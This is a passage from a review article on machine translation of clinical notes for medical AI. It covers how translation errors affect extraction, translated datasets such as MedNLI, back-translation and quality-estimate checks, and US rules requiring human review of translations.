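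Other studies suggest that current models can extract facts from original notes about as reliably as people do, in several languages. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared the models' average scores with the agreement between human annotators. On soft-tissue tumour reports, the models scored 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch, compared with annotator agreement of 0.73 and 0.68. On Czech sarcoma reports, the models scored 0.76 and annotator agreement was 0.78. The models may have scored lower in Dutch only because those reports were harder to code, for people as well. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* reports high accuracy on Hungarian pathology reports, although Hungarian has complicated word endings and relatively little training text.

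On this evidence, a hospital with a capable recent model should normally let it read the original notes. Translating first makes sense when the only affordable model is weak in the hospital's language, or when an essential tool exists only in English. Even then, the hospital can take facts such as sex from the original and use the English for the rest. Hospitals should test both options on their own notes before choosing, since the Dutch model did equally well in both languages on almost every item but failed on one. None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026, which probably translate better and need translation less.

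### Effects on decisions about patients

Much less is known about how these errors affect care. The Korean and Chinese studies come closest to showing this, because a diagnosis guides treatment, but in both studies software made the diagnosis and nobody acted on it. In practice, a doctor would normally have examined the patient or seen the scans and could reject a strange suggestion.

In the Korean study, Kim and colleagues split their notes into 63 with few translation errors and 137 with more, and found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between the two groups. But a choice among four broad diagnoses draws on the whole interview, so one wrong word rarely changes it. A drug dose or an allergy may appear only once in a note, in which case nothing else in the note would correct an error in it.

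*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) measured what happens when a small, plausible change enters a record that a language model later reads, though the study did not involve translation. It used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, the American hospital database. For each admission, a language model rewrote a passage of a note in neutral terms, then made a second version that differed only in mentioning an unconfirmed diagnosis as a possibility. Another model read each version of the record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

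The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries because of the change when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that seldom does, a difference that could be due to chance. Five other models carried such diagnoses into their summaries at rates from 2.5% to 31.2%. They almost always kept the hedge, and stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Standard measures of summary quality did not change detectably. Similarly, BLEU barely changes when one word reverses the meaning of a long translation.

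A doctor on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which version was which. He judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported by the record. Seven of those had reached the summary, and he rated five of the seven as likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. One doctor and seven cases can't give a reliable rate, but he directly judged how such errors could affect a patient, which the translation studies did not do.

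In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model reword existing notes without changing their content, and the later summaries were about as good as before. By analogy, machine translation alone should not make a note worse for a later reader, as long as the facts are intact. A translation error changes the facts, and like the added diagnoses, the change is hard to notice. Translating "c/w" as "shows", for instance, would even remove the hedge, which the models in this study nearly always preserved.

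The rates may not carry over to translation. Liu and colleagues altered one passage and left the rest of the record alone, so the reading model could use the remaining notes to discount the addition. A translation system processes every note, and if it misreads a local term in one, it will probably misread it in the others. The later notes would then seem to confirm the error.

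## Translated notes as training data and test sets

A mistranslated note in a hospital's records can harm one patient, but the same mistake in a dataset reaches every model trained or tested on it.

Researchers translate English datasets because most labelled medical texts are in English and labelling new ones is slow and expensive. Someone with medical training has to read each text and mark the diagnoses in it or judge what can be inferred from it. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2024), in *Annotation-preserving machine translation of English corpora*, wanted to test two Dutch extraction tools that nobody had publicly evaluated, but found no labelled Dutch notes.

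Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, translated 49,147 entries from 11 medical datasets to produce more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages. Small models they trained on this data scored nearly 40% higher on average than the original models, though the tests came from the same translation process. One of the 11 datasets is MedNLI, which Phan and colleagues had already translated into Vietnamese.

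### A damaged label

Translated versions of MedNLI keep the original label for each sentence pair, which records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the translation changes the meaning of the first sentence, the label may no longer be correct.

The Vietnamese system's translation of "Patient is post op" as "Patient is recovered" shows how. The second sentences in this table are invented.

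| Second sentence | Label with "Patient is post op" | Correct label with "Patient is recovered" |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had surgery recently. | Follows | Neither |
| The patient has never had surgery. | Contradicts | Neither |
| The patient is still unwell. | Neither | Contradicts |

All three old labels are now wrong. In a test set, a model that reads the Vietnamese correctly loses three points, while a model that ignores the first sentence and guesses may gain one. Training on the first pair would teach a model that people who have recovered from something have had surgery. Phan and colleagues corrected this sentence by hand, so the error is not in their published dataset, but a team that skipped the correction would have had no warning of it.

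The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let $d$ be the share of test items with damaged labels, $a$ a model's accuracy on the sound items, and $g$ the share of damaged items on which it happens to give the old label. Its measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-d)\,a + d\,g$$

Suppose 5% of the labels in a test set are damaged. A strong model that is right on 90% of the items with undamaged labels and never gives a damaged label scores 85.5%. A weak model that is right on 60% of the undamaged items and guesses among the three labels on the rest scores about 58.7%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 27 because the damage lowers the strong model's score more. A perfect model would score at most 95%.

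Translation errors do less harm in training data than in test sets, because one wrong pair among thousands has little influence. But if the translation system misreads "post op" every time, the model learns the same error from every pair that contains it.

Errors in numbers can also make labels wrong. *RuMedBench* (2022) describes a Russian version of MedNLI, for which the researchers ran every text through two automatic translation services. They found the raw output poor and had a person correct each item, which included changing Fahrenheit to Celsius, feet to metres, and ABO blood groups to the numbers that Russian doctors use. If the first sentence of a pair gives a temperature and the second says that the patient has a fever, a conversion error can make the label wrong.

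### How far translation moves a score

*HealMed* (2026) measures the effect directly. The dataset has 1,000 medical questions and sentence pairs in nine languages, and most of its translations came from the collection by Yang and colleagues. Two medical experts checked and corrected every translated item. The researchers also kept the uncorrected versions and ran 14 models on both versions of the multiple-choice questions and sentence pairs.

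The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness, but correcting them still changed the models' scores. Ignoring direction, the average change in a model's score on a dataset was 3.8 percentage points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. Some of that change is chance, because the six datasets have about 100 items each and one changed answer moves a model's score by about a point.

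The averages over all 14 models are steadier. On MedNLI, the only one of the six test sets drawn from hospital notes, correcting the translations raised the average score by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 in Swahili, as one would expect if machine translation had made some labels wrong.

Correction can also lower scores. On open-ended questions graded by a language model, scores were lower on the corrected version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The researchers suspect that the grader favoured the literal wording of machine translation.

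When a model does worse in another language, translation errors may be part of the reason, especially if the gap is small. On the corrected items, the models averaged 28.9 points lower in Zulu than in English, and bad translation can't explain a gap that remains after experts have fixed the text. In Thai the gap was only 5.9 points, about as much as correction typically changed a single model's score on a single dataset. A researcher with only machine-translated Thai questions could easily confuse the effect of translation errors with a real weakness in the model's ability in Thai.

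### Carrying marks on words across languages

A MedNLI label applies to a whole pair of sentences, but labels in datasets for extraction tools mark particular words, whose positions can change in translation. Seinen and colleagues give the phrase "Temporary kidney enlargement in the newborn infant", in which "kidney enlargement" runs from character 10 to character 28 and has its own UMLS code. In Dutch, that becomes the single word *niervergroting*, from character 11 to character 25. There are three common ways to find the label's new position.

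Before translation, Seinen and colleagues enclosed each marked phrase and its code in square brackets. They had Google Translate or GPT-4 Turbo translate the whole text, then used a simple search pattern to extract the brackets from the Dutch. A second method translates the plain text and then runs an alignment program, which matches each word with its counterpart in the translation. A third gives the original and the finished translation to a language model, which marks the matching phrases.

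Each method slips in its own way.

| Method | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, Google | "patients" | A bracket landed in the wrong place, so the search pattern missed the mark |
| Brackets, GPT-4 Turbo | "Selection" | The Dutch *De keuze* is correct, but the brackets disappeared |
| Alignment | "daily" | The mark covers only *jour* ("day") in the French *par jour* |
| Alignment | "in morning and night" | The mark also takes in "240 mg", a drug's strength |
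| Alignment | "three units" | German puts other words between *drei* and *Einheiten*, so the mark splits in two |
| Language model | "HCC" (a liver cancer), twice in one sentence | The Vietnamese keeps the first "HCC" and translates the second, so one label covers two forms |

The last example comes from *En-ViMedNER*, for which Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) translated 4,392 PubMed abstracts into Vietnamese, had medical students and doctors correct the translations, and used GPT-5.2 to transfer the marks. In a sample of 450 sentences, 98.32% of the transferred marks were exactly right before anyone corrected them. The "HCC" error came from the corrected translation, not from GPT-5.2.

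### Dutch versions of American notes

Seinen and colleagues translated the same abstracts into Dutch, along with 432 American clinical notes and 200 short texts that already had a Dutch version. In the notes, Google lost about 0.5% of the 20,318 marks and GPT-4 Turbo about 2.1%. In the abstracts, where marks are much denser, GPT-4 Turbo lost 5.9%. It mostly dropped marks on general words such as "investigates" and "comparison", and rarely those on diseases, so the larger loss matters less for a dataset meant to test whether software finds diagnoses.

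Averaged over the datasets, two extraction tools, MedSpaCy and MedCAT, did about equally well on the English and Dutch versions. Using Google or GPT-4 Turbo for the translation made no significant difference. The best models had F1 scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

This is decent evidence that most medical terms were translated correctly, because a tool that looks words up in a Dutch dictionary would miss many mistranslated ones. The evidence is weaker for the versions of MedCAT that the researchers trained on translated text. If a translation system always turned "post op" into *hersteld* (Dutch for "recovered"), the brackets would keep the code for "post op" attached to *hersteld* in both the training and test notes. The model would learn the false pairing, and the test would count it as correct.

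The translated notes still describe American hospitals, and Seinen and colleagues say new datasets built from texts in the target language and setting remain preferable. Their data agreement prevents them from publishing the Dutch notes, so other teams can download only the abstracts and the short texts.

### Translate the training set, the test text or nothing

A team that has labeled English notes but needs to process notes in another language, such as French, has three options. It can translate the English training set into French and train a model on the translation. It can train an English model and translate each French note into English when it arrives, as the Paris hospital study did. Or it can train a multilingual model on the English data and use it directly on French notes, relying on the model's pretraining in both languages.

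Fontaine, Gaschi and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Clinical NER*, compared all three on finding drug names, strengths, doses, forms, frequencies and durations. The training data were 16,656 English sentences from health records, and the tests were 100 sentences from French prescriptions and 30 from German physicians. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for three multilingual models, with the translation and alignment programs the researchers had picked in advance.

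| Model | Test language | No translation | Training set translated | Test text translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilmBERT (small) | French | 65.9 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| | German | 64.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| XLM-R Base | French | 79.1 | 74.6 | 74.2 |
| | German | 72.2 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| XLM-R Large | French | 77.9 | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| | German | 78.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |

Translation helped the small model but mostly did nothing for the larger ones, which matches the later finding that strong models gain little from translating notes into English. The larger models did slightly better when the training set was translated rather than the test set. Fontaine and colleagues explain that a large model can still learn the general pattern from training data with some errors, while an error in the test text directly affects the score. In a hospital, such an error would end up in a patient's data. Translating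 each note also made the system about eight times slower.

The differences are small given how small the tests are. The German set has 119 marked items, so each item changes the score by roughly a point, and another 30 sentences could easily change the ranking of the three methods for XLM-R Large in German.

The choice of alignment program had a larger effect than most of the differences in the table. One program made far fewer errors than its rival on a general French benchmark, but the model trained with its marks did worse on the prescriptions. Nearly all of the gap was in frequencies, with an F1 score of 50.2 against 72.0, because the program tended to drop small words such as *par*. The general benchmark did not reveal this problem because ordinary prose rarely includes dosing frequencies.

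Vo and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for translated training data. Their best Vietnamese-trained model had an F1 of 52.70 on the Vietnamese test, against 36.54 for the best model trained only on the English originals. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because the Vietnamese training and test sentences went through the same translation system, editors and label transfer, and a model could learn patterns from the training sentences that also appear in the test. The French and German tests contained real French and German, so they are the fairer comparison despite their size.

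### Relations between concepts in Turkish

Some labels describe how two marked items are related, and translating a verb slightly differently can make them wrong. Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text*, built an English and Turkish dataset from American discharge summaries and progress reports. Its eight relations include "treatment is administered for medical problem" and "treatment improves medical problem". In one sentence, doctors "managed" a patient's hypertension with a beta blocker, and the label is "administered for". If a translator had written that the drug brought the blood pressure under control, "improves" would have been the better label.

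The team took more care than most. DeepL produced the first draft, and medical students corrected the terminology. Two senior doctors then reviewed 100 of the 2,000 selected sentences, and a professional translator who is also a retired doctor edited a subset. The researchers marked the Turkish words by hand, which avoids alignment errors.

The 2024 models still did somewhat worse in Turkish, with a best score of 0.888 compared with 0.918 in English. With the same method and five examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.870 in Turkish and 0.906 in English, a difference of about 18 of the 500 test sentences. Aidynkyzy and colleagues attribute the gap to the scarcity of Turkish resources and to the language's grammar, which packs a lot of meaning into word endings. Both explanations are plausible, but 18 damaged labels among the 500 would have the same effect, and the senior doctors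 saw only one sentence in twenty.

### Tests that are too clean

Damaged labels usually make a model look worse than it is. Correcting misspellings in translation can make it look better than it is, and careful teams are the most likely to correct them. Phan and colleagues corrected the Vietnamese translation of "The infant was born at herm" to say that the baby was born at term. This correction is right and makes the label valid again, but the English test still has the misspelling, so the Vietnamese models had an easier task. Preserving the difficulty would have meant misspelling the Vietnamese on purpose.

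Phan and colleagues' model got 81.65% of the Vietnamese pairs right, the best of the four they compared. When Moradi and colleagues put common misspellings into the English pairs, ClinicalBERT's accuracy dropped by more than eight points. The Vietnamese score doesn't show whether Phan and colleagues' model would lose as much accuracy on notes from a real ward.

Uncorrected machine translation also produces clean text, but this is more dangerous because the text can contain clinical errors. If a system translates "sotesophytes" as flu, the Vietnamese is spelled perfectly, but the test now contains a wrong diagnosis instead of the original misspelling.

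*MultiGraSCCo* (Baroud, Otto and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for training and testing software that finds personal details in clinical texts so that hospitals can remove them. It comes from 63 artificial German documents whose creators added typing errors to make them realistic. Before translating the documents into nine languages, Baroud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 correct the errors and write out the abbreviations, and they acknowledge that the translations therefore lack both. They add that the texts may not reflect how clinicians write in each country, and that models still need testing on real patient data. A program that does well on the corrected Polish version could miss a misspelt surname in a real Polish note, leaving the patient's name in a file that the hospital believes is anonymous.

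Text can be cleaned long before it is translated. Yang and colleagues removed 3,222 of their original entries for being incomplete, irrelevant or disorganised, though many genuine notes fit that description. Fontaine and colleagues scanned real French prescriptions but discarded the sentences that their text-recognition software had read badly. Vo and colleagues used journal abstracts, which were clean from the start, and warn that models trained on them may do worse on clinical notes.

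Building each test from texts in its own language avoids translation errors, but it makes the languages harder to compare. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for English, Chinese and Arabic in *MedErrBench*, mostly by turning exam questions into case notes. Clinicians who reviewed the items still found problems in about 12% of the Arabic ones, including outdated procedures. They rated 65% of the English items as hard but only 16% of the Arabic ones, so a model could score higher in Arabic because the questions were easier.

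## Ways to prevent and catch the errors

A hospital that only wants a correct translation has no reason to keep the typing errors in its notes, though removing them from a test set makes the test too easy. Cleaning up a note before translation is also the earliest chance to stop an error, and the staff who wrote the note can check the result because it is still in their language.

### Cleaning up the text

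Baroud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to clean up the 63 artificial German documents in MultiGraSCCo, a dataset they published in March 2026. Two student assistants, both native German speakers and one with a medical background, first marked every typing error and abbreviation by hand. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 each document with a list of its errors and a list of its abbreviations, and told it to correct the errors, write out the abbreviations and change nothing else. Some items were on both lists because abbreviations can also be mistyped.

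The assistants checked 15 of the cleaned documents. GPT-4.1 had corrected all the typing errors and expanded over 96% of the abbreviations correctly, and the assistants fixed the rest. Baroud and colleagues report checking only these 15, so the other 48 probably still contain a few wrong expansions.

GPT-4.1 then translated the documents into nine languages. For each language, at least two native speakers who were doctors or medical students and spoke fluent German rated ten documents from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (perfect). The average rating for preserving meaning was 6.34. Raters noted wrong medical terms in the Arabic, Turkish and Persian translations, and said the Russian, Turkish and Italian ones sometimes read like word-for-word German.

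These ratings are good evidence that a 2025 model can translate tidy clinical text, but weaker evidence that cleaning up the text improves translation, because the team did not translate the untidy originals for comparison. An average rating also gives little indication of how many documents contained a dangerous error.

A model that expands 96% of abbreviations correctly can still make at least one error in many notes, because a note contains many abbreviations. If the model expands each one correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ abbreviations in a note right with probability $p^n$.

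| Accuracy per abbreviation | Notes fully right with 10 abbreviations | Notes fully right with 40 abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 96% | 66% | 20% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

If each abbreviation has a 96% chance of being expanded correctly, a note with 40 abbreviations will have all of them right about one time in five, and will contain 1.6 wrong expansions on average. Forty is a plausible number, since the German documents average nearly 700 words and punctuation marks, and about one word in ten in discharge documents is an abbreviation.

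Real errors are not independent. If "HT" occurs six times in a note, a model will usually get it right all six times or wrong all six times. The errors are therefore concentrated in fewer notes, and more than a fifth of notes have none, though the average is still 1.6 per note. Some of those errors will be harmless, such as a wrongly expanded academic title.

The calculation also assumes that every abbreviation has been found. Student assistants had done this, but a hospital would leave it to software. The small general models that Aithal and colleagues tested detected 98.8% of abbreviations in edited prose. At that rate, the share of notes that are fully and correctly expanded falls from about 20% to about 12%. Detection would be harder in notes where an abbreviation looks like an ordinary word, such as "is" for incentive spirometry.

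### What clean-up leaves behind

Cleaning up notes before translation predates language models. *Translating Electronic Health Record Notes from English to Spanish* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2015) tested NoteAid, a system that matched phrases in American notes to UMLS concepts, replaced technical terms with everyday ones and wrote out abbreviations. Google Translate or Microsoft's Bing Translator then translated the result. At the time, both were statistical systems that assembled translations from phrases in their training data.

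On three real notes with 108 sentences, the replacement step lowered the average BLEU score from 21.3 to 18.2 with Bing and from 14.1 to 11.1 with Google. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the reference translations, which professionals had made from the original jargon, so a translation in everyday words could not match them. That is plausible, but a bilingual expert who compared the two Google versions without knowing which was which also rated the one without replacements slightly higher on two of the three notes. He found that the replacements simplified the jargon well but introduced inconsistencies.

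The published examples show some of those inconsistencies. One lung examination checks whether the patient's wheezing is "at or near baseline", meaning the usual state for that patient. With the replacement step, both systems added *visión* to the Spanish, apparently because the program had matched "baseline" to a term about eyesight. One output also has *lindo* ("pretty") where the note describes poor blood flow in the leg veins. The abbreviation "b/l", for "bilateral", went through both systems unexpanded.

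Replacing words does not repair a sentence with missing grammar either. One note reads "Acute renal failure with neutropenia likely medication induced", meaning that a drug probably caused the kidney failure and the low white blood cell count. The human translator added *probablemente debido a* ("probably due to") to make the connection clear. None of the five systems in the study translated the sentence correctly, and one combination with NoteAid produced something like "probable induced medications".

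A modern language model could turn such fragments into full sentences before translation, but it may also add facts that aren't in the notes, as GPT-3.5 did when it rewrote the psychiatric notes. According to *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), a team at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid still found invented clinical details, oversimplification and incoherence when it tested newer language models on this task.

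Narrow clean-up is therefore safer than a free rewrite. Two good models are Baroud and colleagues' instruction to change only the listed items and the Korean system that keeps the original abbreviation in brackets after its expansion. A program can also compare the numbers before and after clean-up, since no digit in a dose, date or test result should change.

### Adapting the translation system

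Even a tidy note contains sentence fragments and words with specialised meanings, and a translation system handles them better if it was trained on similar text. Hardly any translated notes are available, so some researchers have made training material from medical terminologies. Soto and colleagues (2019), cited by Han and colleagues, used the terms and relations in SNOMED CT for translation between Basque and Spanish.

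A relation in a medical terminology links two entries, such as a disease and the part of the body it affects. A program can use these relations to write training sentences without patient records. For example, if it has the names for pneumonia and lung in both languages, it could put them into a fixed pattern such as "X affects the Y" to produce a pair of matching sentences. These pairs teach the translation system rare terms but not shorthand, because the sentences are all complete and correctly spelt.

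Han and colleagues randomly sampled their 250,000 English–Spanish segments from a collection of medical sentences, glossaries and terminologies. They concluded that cleaner data and further training help more than a very large model. The small Marian model did best on case reports, which supports part of this conclusion. But all three of their systems received further training, so the scores don't show how much it added, and no experiment varied how clean the data were.

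The best evidence that adaptation helps with notes comes from Li and colleagues' older systems, which gained at least 20 BLEU points after training on only 2,171 sentence pairs from discharge summaries. Training on general medical text helps less. Phan and colleagues' system caught up on translating journal abstracts after training on a million of them, but it still translated "post op" as "recovered".

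Martos and colleagues adapted Microsoft's translator using their hospital's own translated documents. This improved its translations in Vietnamese, for which they had 433 documents, but not in Spanish, for which they had more than four times as many. Bilingual staff who compared the adapted and standard versions without knowing which was which noticed differences mainly in formatting and in the language, which was more complex after adaptation.

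Two sets of instructions per language are weak evidence for that judgement, but the result makes sense because education documents for families contain few of the abbreviations that cause errors. The Vietnamese system was still unsafe after adaptation, with clinically impactful errors in 41% of the sections.

A general language model can use a glossary without further training, because the user can put it in the prompt. Baroud and colleagues also named a target country for each language, such as Syria for Arabic and the United States for English, so that dates would follow one format. Adding a single line restored the "splinter infarcts" in the Dutch brain scan reports.

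That line worked because the researchers already knew which term was going wrong. A glossary will miss most abbreviations that appear only once. A hospital also needs a separate glossary for each department, because expanding "MS" as mitral stenosis is right in the heart clinic but wrong in neurology.

### Translating the output back

Many doctors who can't read a translation check it by back-translation, in which software translates the text back into the original language and the doctor compares the result with the original note. Translation researchers have long disliked this method. A difference between the two texts can come from either translation step, and an error in the first step goes unnoticed if the second happens to reverse it.

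The translations in the table are real outputs from the Vietnamese system and the systems in the NoteAid study. The back-translations are what a competent system would probably write.

| In the note | Translation | Translated back | Does the reader see the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has no PMH | "PMH" copied into Vietnamese | Patient has no PMH | No |
| The infant was born at herm | Born at "Herm", as a place | The baby was born at Herm | Barely, since only a capital letter has changed |
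| We are redrawing blood cultures | Spanish *redibujando*, drawing a picture again | We are redrawing blood cultures | No |
| Patient is post op | Recovered | The patient has recovered | Yes |
| The patient had an sotesophytes | Flu | The patient has flu | Yes |

If the system copies an abbreviation unchanged, back-translation returns the original text, so the sentence passes the check perfectly even though the Vietnamese reader may not understand it. The same happens if "HT" is copied from German into English and back, although a reader of the English version would have taken it for hypertension. The misspelling "Herm" for "term" is harder to catch in one respect, because a doctor who knows that the baby was born at term will easily overlook a single wrong letter that was already in the note.

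Back-translation can also hide a mistranslation. In English, "redrawing" can mean taking blood again or drawing a picture again, but the Spanish word means only the second. Translating it back into English gives "redrawing" again, and the doctor reads it as taking blood.

Back-translation also catches the loss of a fact in some records but not others. The English version of a Polish summary may read only "the patient was admitted", which leaves out the patient's sex. Translating that back into Polish would probably produce the masculine form, so the check would reveal the loss only in a girl's record.

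A much simpler program could catch the copied strings that back-translation misses. It would list every word that appears in both the note and the translation, apart from numbers, drug names and abbreviations that both languages use, such as QRS. The list would include "PMH", "Herm", "delerium" and "HT". This suggestion is untested, but it would take almost no effort.

### What doctors catch with help

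In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested how well such aids work in a randomised experiment. They deliberately chose 28 difficult sentences, some with ambiguous words, from six real emergency department discharge instructions in San Francisco and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual doctors judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and rated nine as a moderate to life-threatening risk.

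Sixty-five doctors who knew no Chinese then decided, sentence by sentence, whether they would give the translation to a patient. They worked first without help, then in a second round 35 of them saw a back-translation, also by Google, and 30 saw a quality estimate. The estimate came from COMET-QE, a neural model that scores a translation using only the source text and the output. The doctors saw its score as one of three messages: that the meaning was consistent with the source, that most of the meaning was kept, or that significant parts were missing.

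The doctors also gave their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. The main measure rewards confidence in right decisions and penalises it in wrong ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \pm\frac{c_s}{5}$$

$S$ is the number of sentences and $c_s$ is the confidence in the decision on sentence $s$. The sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A doctor who is fully confident on all 28 sentences and right on 20 scores 100 × (20 − 8)/28, or about 43.

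Both groups did poorly without help. The quality estimate raised its group's average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised its group's average only from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could be due to chance. For dangerous sentences, however, back-translation seemed to help more than the quality estimate.

| Sentence in the instructions | Risk of the Chinese version | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
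|---|---|---|---|
| A seizure diagnosis with a week of "clonazepam bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| How often to take two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons "drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Fainting due to a "vasovagal response" | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Avoid "NSAIDs" and aspirin for pain | Mild | 31% | 23% |

A "bridge" is a short course of one drug that covers the time until another takes effect. The Chinese translation contained a garbled version of the phrase, and the back-translation evidently looked odd enough to alarm nearly everyone. The last row shows the risk for clinical notes. "NSAIDs", a class of painkillers, is the only abbreviation of its kind in the table, and more than two thirds of the doctors with a back-translation made the wrong decision, possibly because the abbreviation came back as "NSAIDs" no matter how it had been translated into Chinese.

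Back-translation helped doctors reject bad translations, and the quality estimate helped them accept good ones. Back-translation's overall score probably stayed low because errors in translating back made some good translations look wrong. Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the two aids complement each other.

The doctors said they would be more confident using the quality estimate in practice (2.6 out of 5) than back-translation (1.6), even though back-translation was more useful for safety. They most wanted a plain statement of whether the translation is correct, with the location and medical type of any error.

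### How much a quality estimate misses

COMET-QE gave its worst message to only two of the nine risky translations. Two got its best message, and the other five got the middle one, that most of the meaning survived. A cautious hospital could send every translation that didn't get the best message to a human translator. That rule would have stopped seven of the nine risky sentences, along with seven of the 19 that carried little or no risk.

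The rule's practical effect depends on how common dangerous sentences are. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Google Translate on emergency department instructions, in which 8% of the Chinese sentences and 2% of the Spanish ones risked clinically significant harm. At the Chinese rate, 80 of every 1,000 sentences would be dangerous. The rule would stop about 62 of them and miss 18. It would also stop about 340 of the 920 safe sentences, so a translator would have to read about 400 sentences to find the 62 dangerous ones.

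These figures are rough, because nine risky sentences are too few to give a reliable rate and the researchers chose difficult sentences. Google's Chinese translation has also improved since 2019. If fewer sentences are dangerous, an even smaller share of the flagged ones will contain a real problem, and reviewers who rarely find anything tend to stop looking closely.

Newer language models can judge the translations instead. In Seibold and colleagues' study of radiology reports, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 were better than the conventional scores at ranking the worst translations, though still far from perfect. Current models probably do better still. A model that judges its own translation may repeat its misreading, so the judge should at least be a different model. It should also be given the whole note rather than one sentence.

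The experiment is limited evidence about clinical notes because it covered one language pair and used discharge instructions, which are mostly full sentences written for patients. The researchers also told the doctors to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made the doctors more willing to accept a flawed text. With a fragment such as "Lungs clear", the reader has less to compare in a back-translation, and a quality estimate is based on less text.

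### Keeping the original and comparing results

The checks described so far lose their value if the hospital throws away the original note. With both texts in the record, a later reader can check what "MFIU" stood for or whether the family history named the mother or the grandmother. If each extracted finding also links to its source sentence in both languages, a bilingual colleague can settle a doubtful diagnosis in seconds instead of rereading the whole note.

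When a tool can process both languages, a hospital can also run it on the original and the translation and compare the answers. Suppose a tool answering a yes-or-no question is wrong on 10% of the originals and 12% of the translations. If the two sets of errors are independent, the answers differ for about 20% of patients, and a person reviews those cases. When the answers agree, they are wrong for about 1.5% of patients.

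The tool's errors on the original and translated notes usually overlap, because a confusing note is confusing in both languages. If the tool is wrong on both versions for 6% of patients, the answers differ for only 10%, and 6.7% of the agreed answers are wrong. The comparison then catches only four in ten of the errors the tool makes on the originals. It can't catch an error the tool makes on both versions, such as wrongly reading "MS" as multiple sclerosis.

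The comparison is more useful for finding systematic losses than for checking individual patients. Counting how often each finding appears in the two sets of results requires no labelled data. In the Dutch study, this count would probably have shown that splinter infarcts were being lost in the English, even without the medical students' answers. In the Polish study, it would have shown a discrepancy in the children's sex.

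If a hospital's AI tool works well on the original notes, the hospital normally doesn't need to translate them for that tool. It makes sense to compare the tool's results on the original and translated versions of a few hundred notes before choosing which to use, and to repeat the comparison when the translation system or the tool changes. If an essential tool works only in English, a general language model can read the originals and give a second opinion.

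### Human review and the American rule

In the United States, federal rules require human review of some machine translations. The rules implement Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The current wording is in title 45, section 92.201 of the federal regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, which the government publishes online in the eCFR.

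Under paragraph (c)(3), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English, "when accuracy is essential", or when the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". Almost any clinical note meets the last condition. The rule doesn't ban machine translation, as Mondaq's legal commentary *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* also notes.

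The review requirement survived two legal changes. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 Section 1557 rules, but those parts concerned gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists them, without Section 92.201, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The online text, current as of 20 July 2026, still contained the requirement.

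Three days later, HHS (2026), the US health department, announced that it was ending "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which had allowed it to act against practices that disadvantaged people of one national origin, even unintentionally. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change is limited to Title VI, so the duty to review translations stands. However, the change removes one of the department's grounds for pursuing hospitals with poor language services, and enforcement may well become less strict.

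It is less clear whether the rule applies to a note that only software reads. Paragraph (a) generally requires meaningful access for people with limited English who are eligible for care or "likely to be directly affected" by a health programme. The answer in each case below is an interpretation of the text, not settled law.

| Use of the machine translation | Does a qualified translator have to review it? |
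|---|---|
| A patient reads her English discharge summary in Spanish | Yes |
| A doctor reads the Spanish records that a new patient brought along | Probably, since the language is technical and her care depends on it |
| A tool reads those translated records and its output affects her treatment | Unclear |
| Researchers translate an archive of notes to train a model | Probably not |

The third case matters most for medical AI. The literal wording of paragraph (c)(3) covers it, because the conditions about accuracy and technical language don't mention who reads the translation. The patient is also directly affected if the tool misses her allergy. But the section as a whole is about helping people with limited English understand and use health services, and a data field is not a communication with anyone. A cautious hospital would review such translations anyway, or at least the facts the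 tool passes on to doctors.

The rule has no force outside the United States, and most of the hospitals in the extraction studies are in Europe. It also doesn't cover cleaning up notes before translation. If one model expands "CP" wrongly in the English and another translates the result accurately, a reviewer who sees only the cleaned text and the Spanish will approve the translation, so reviewers also need the note as the doctor typed it.

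### What reviewers can realistically do

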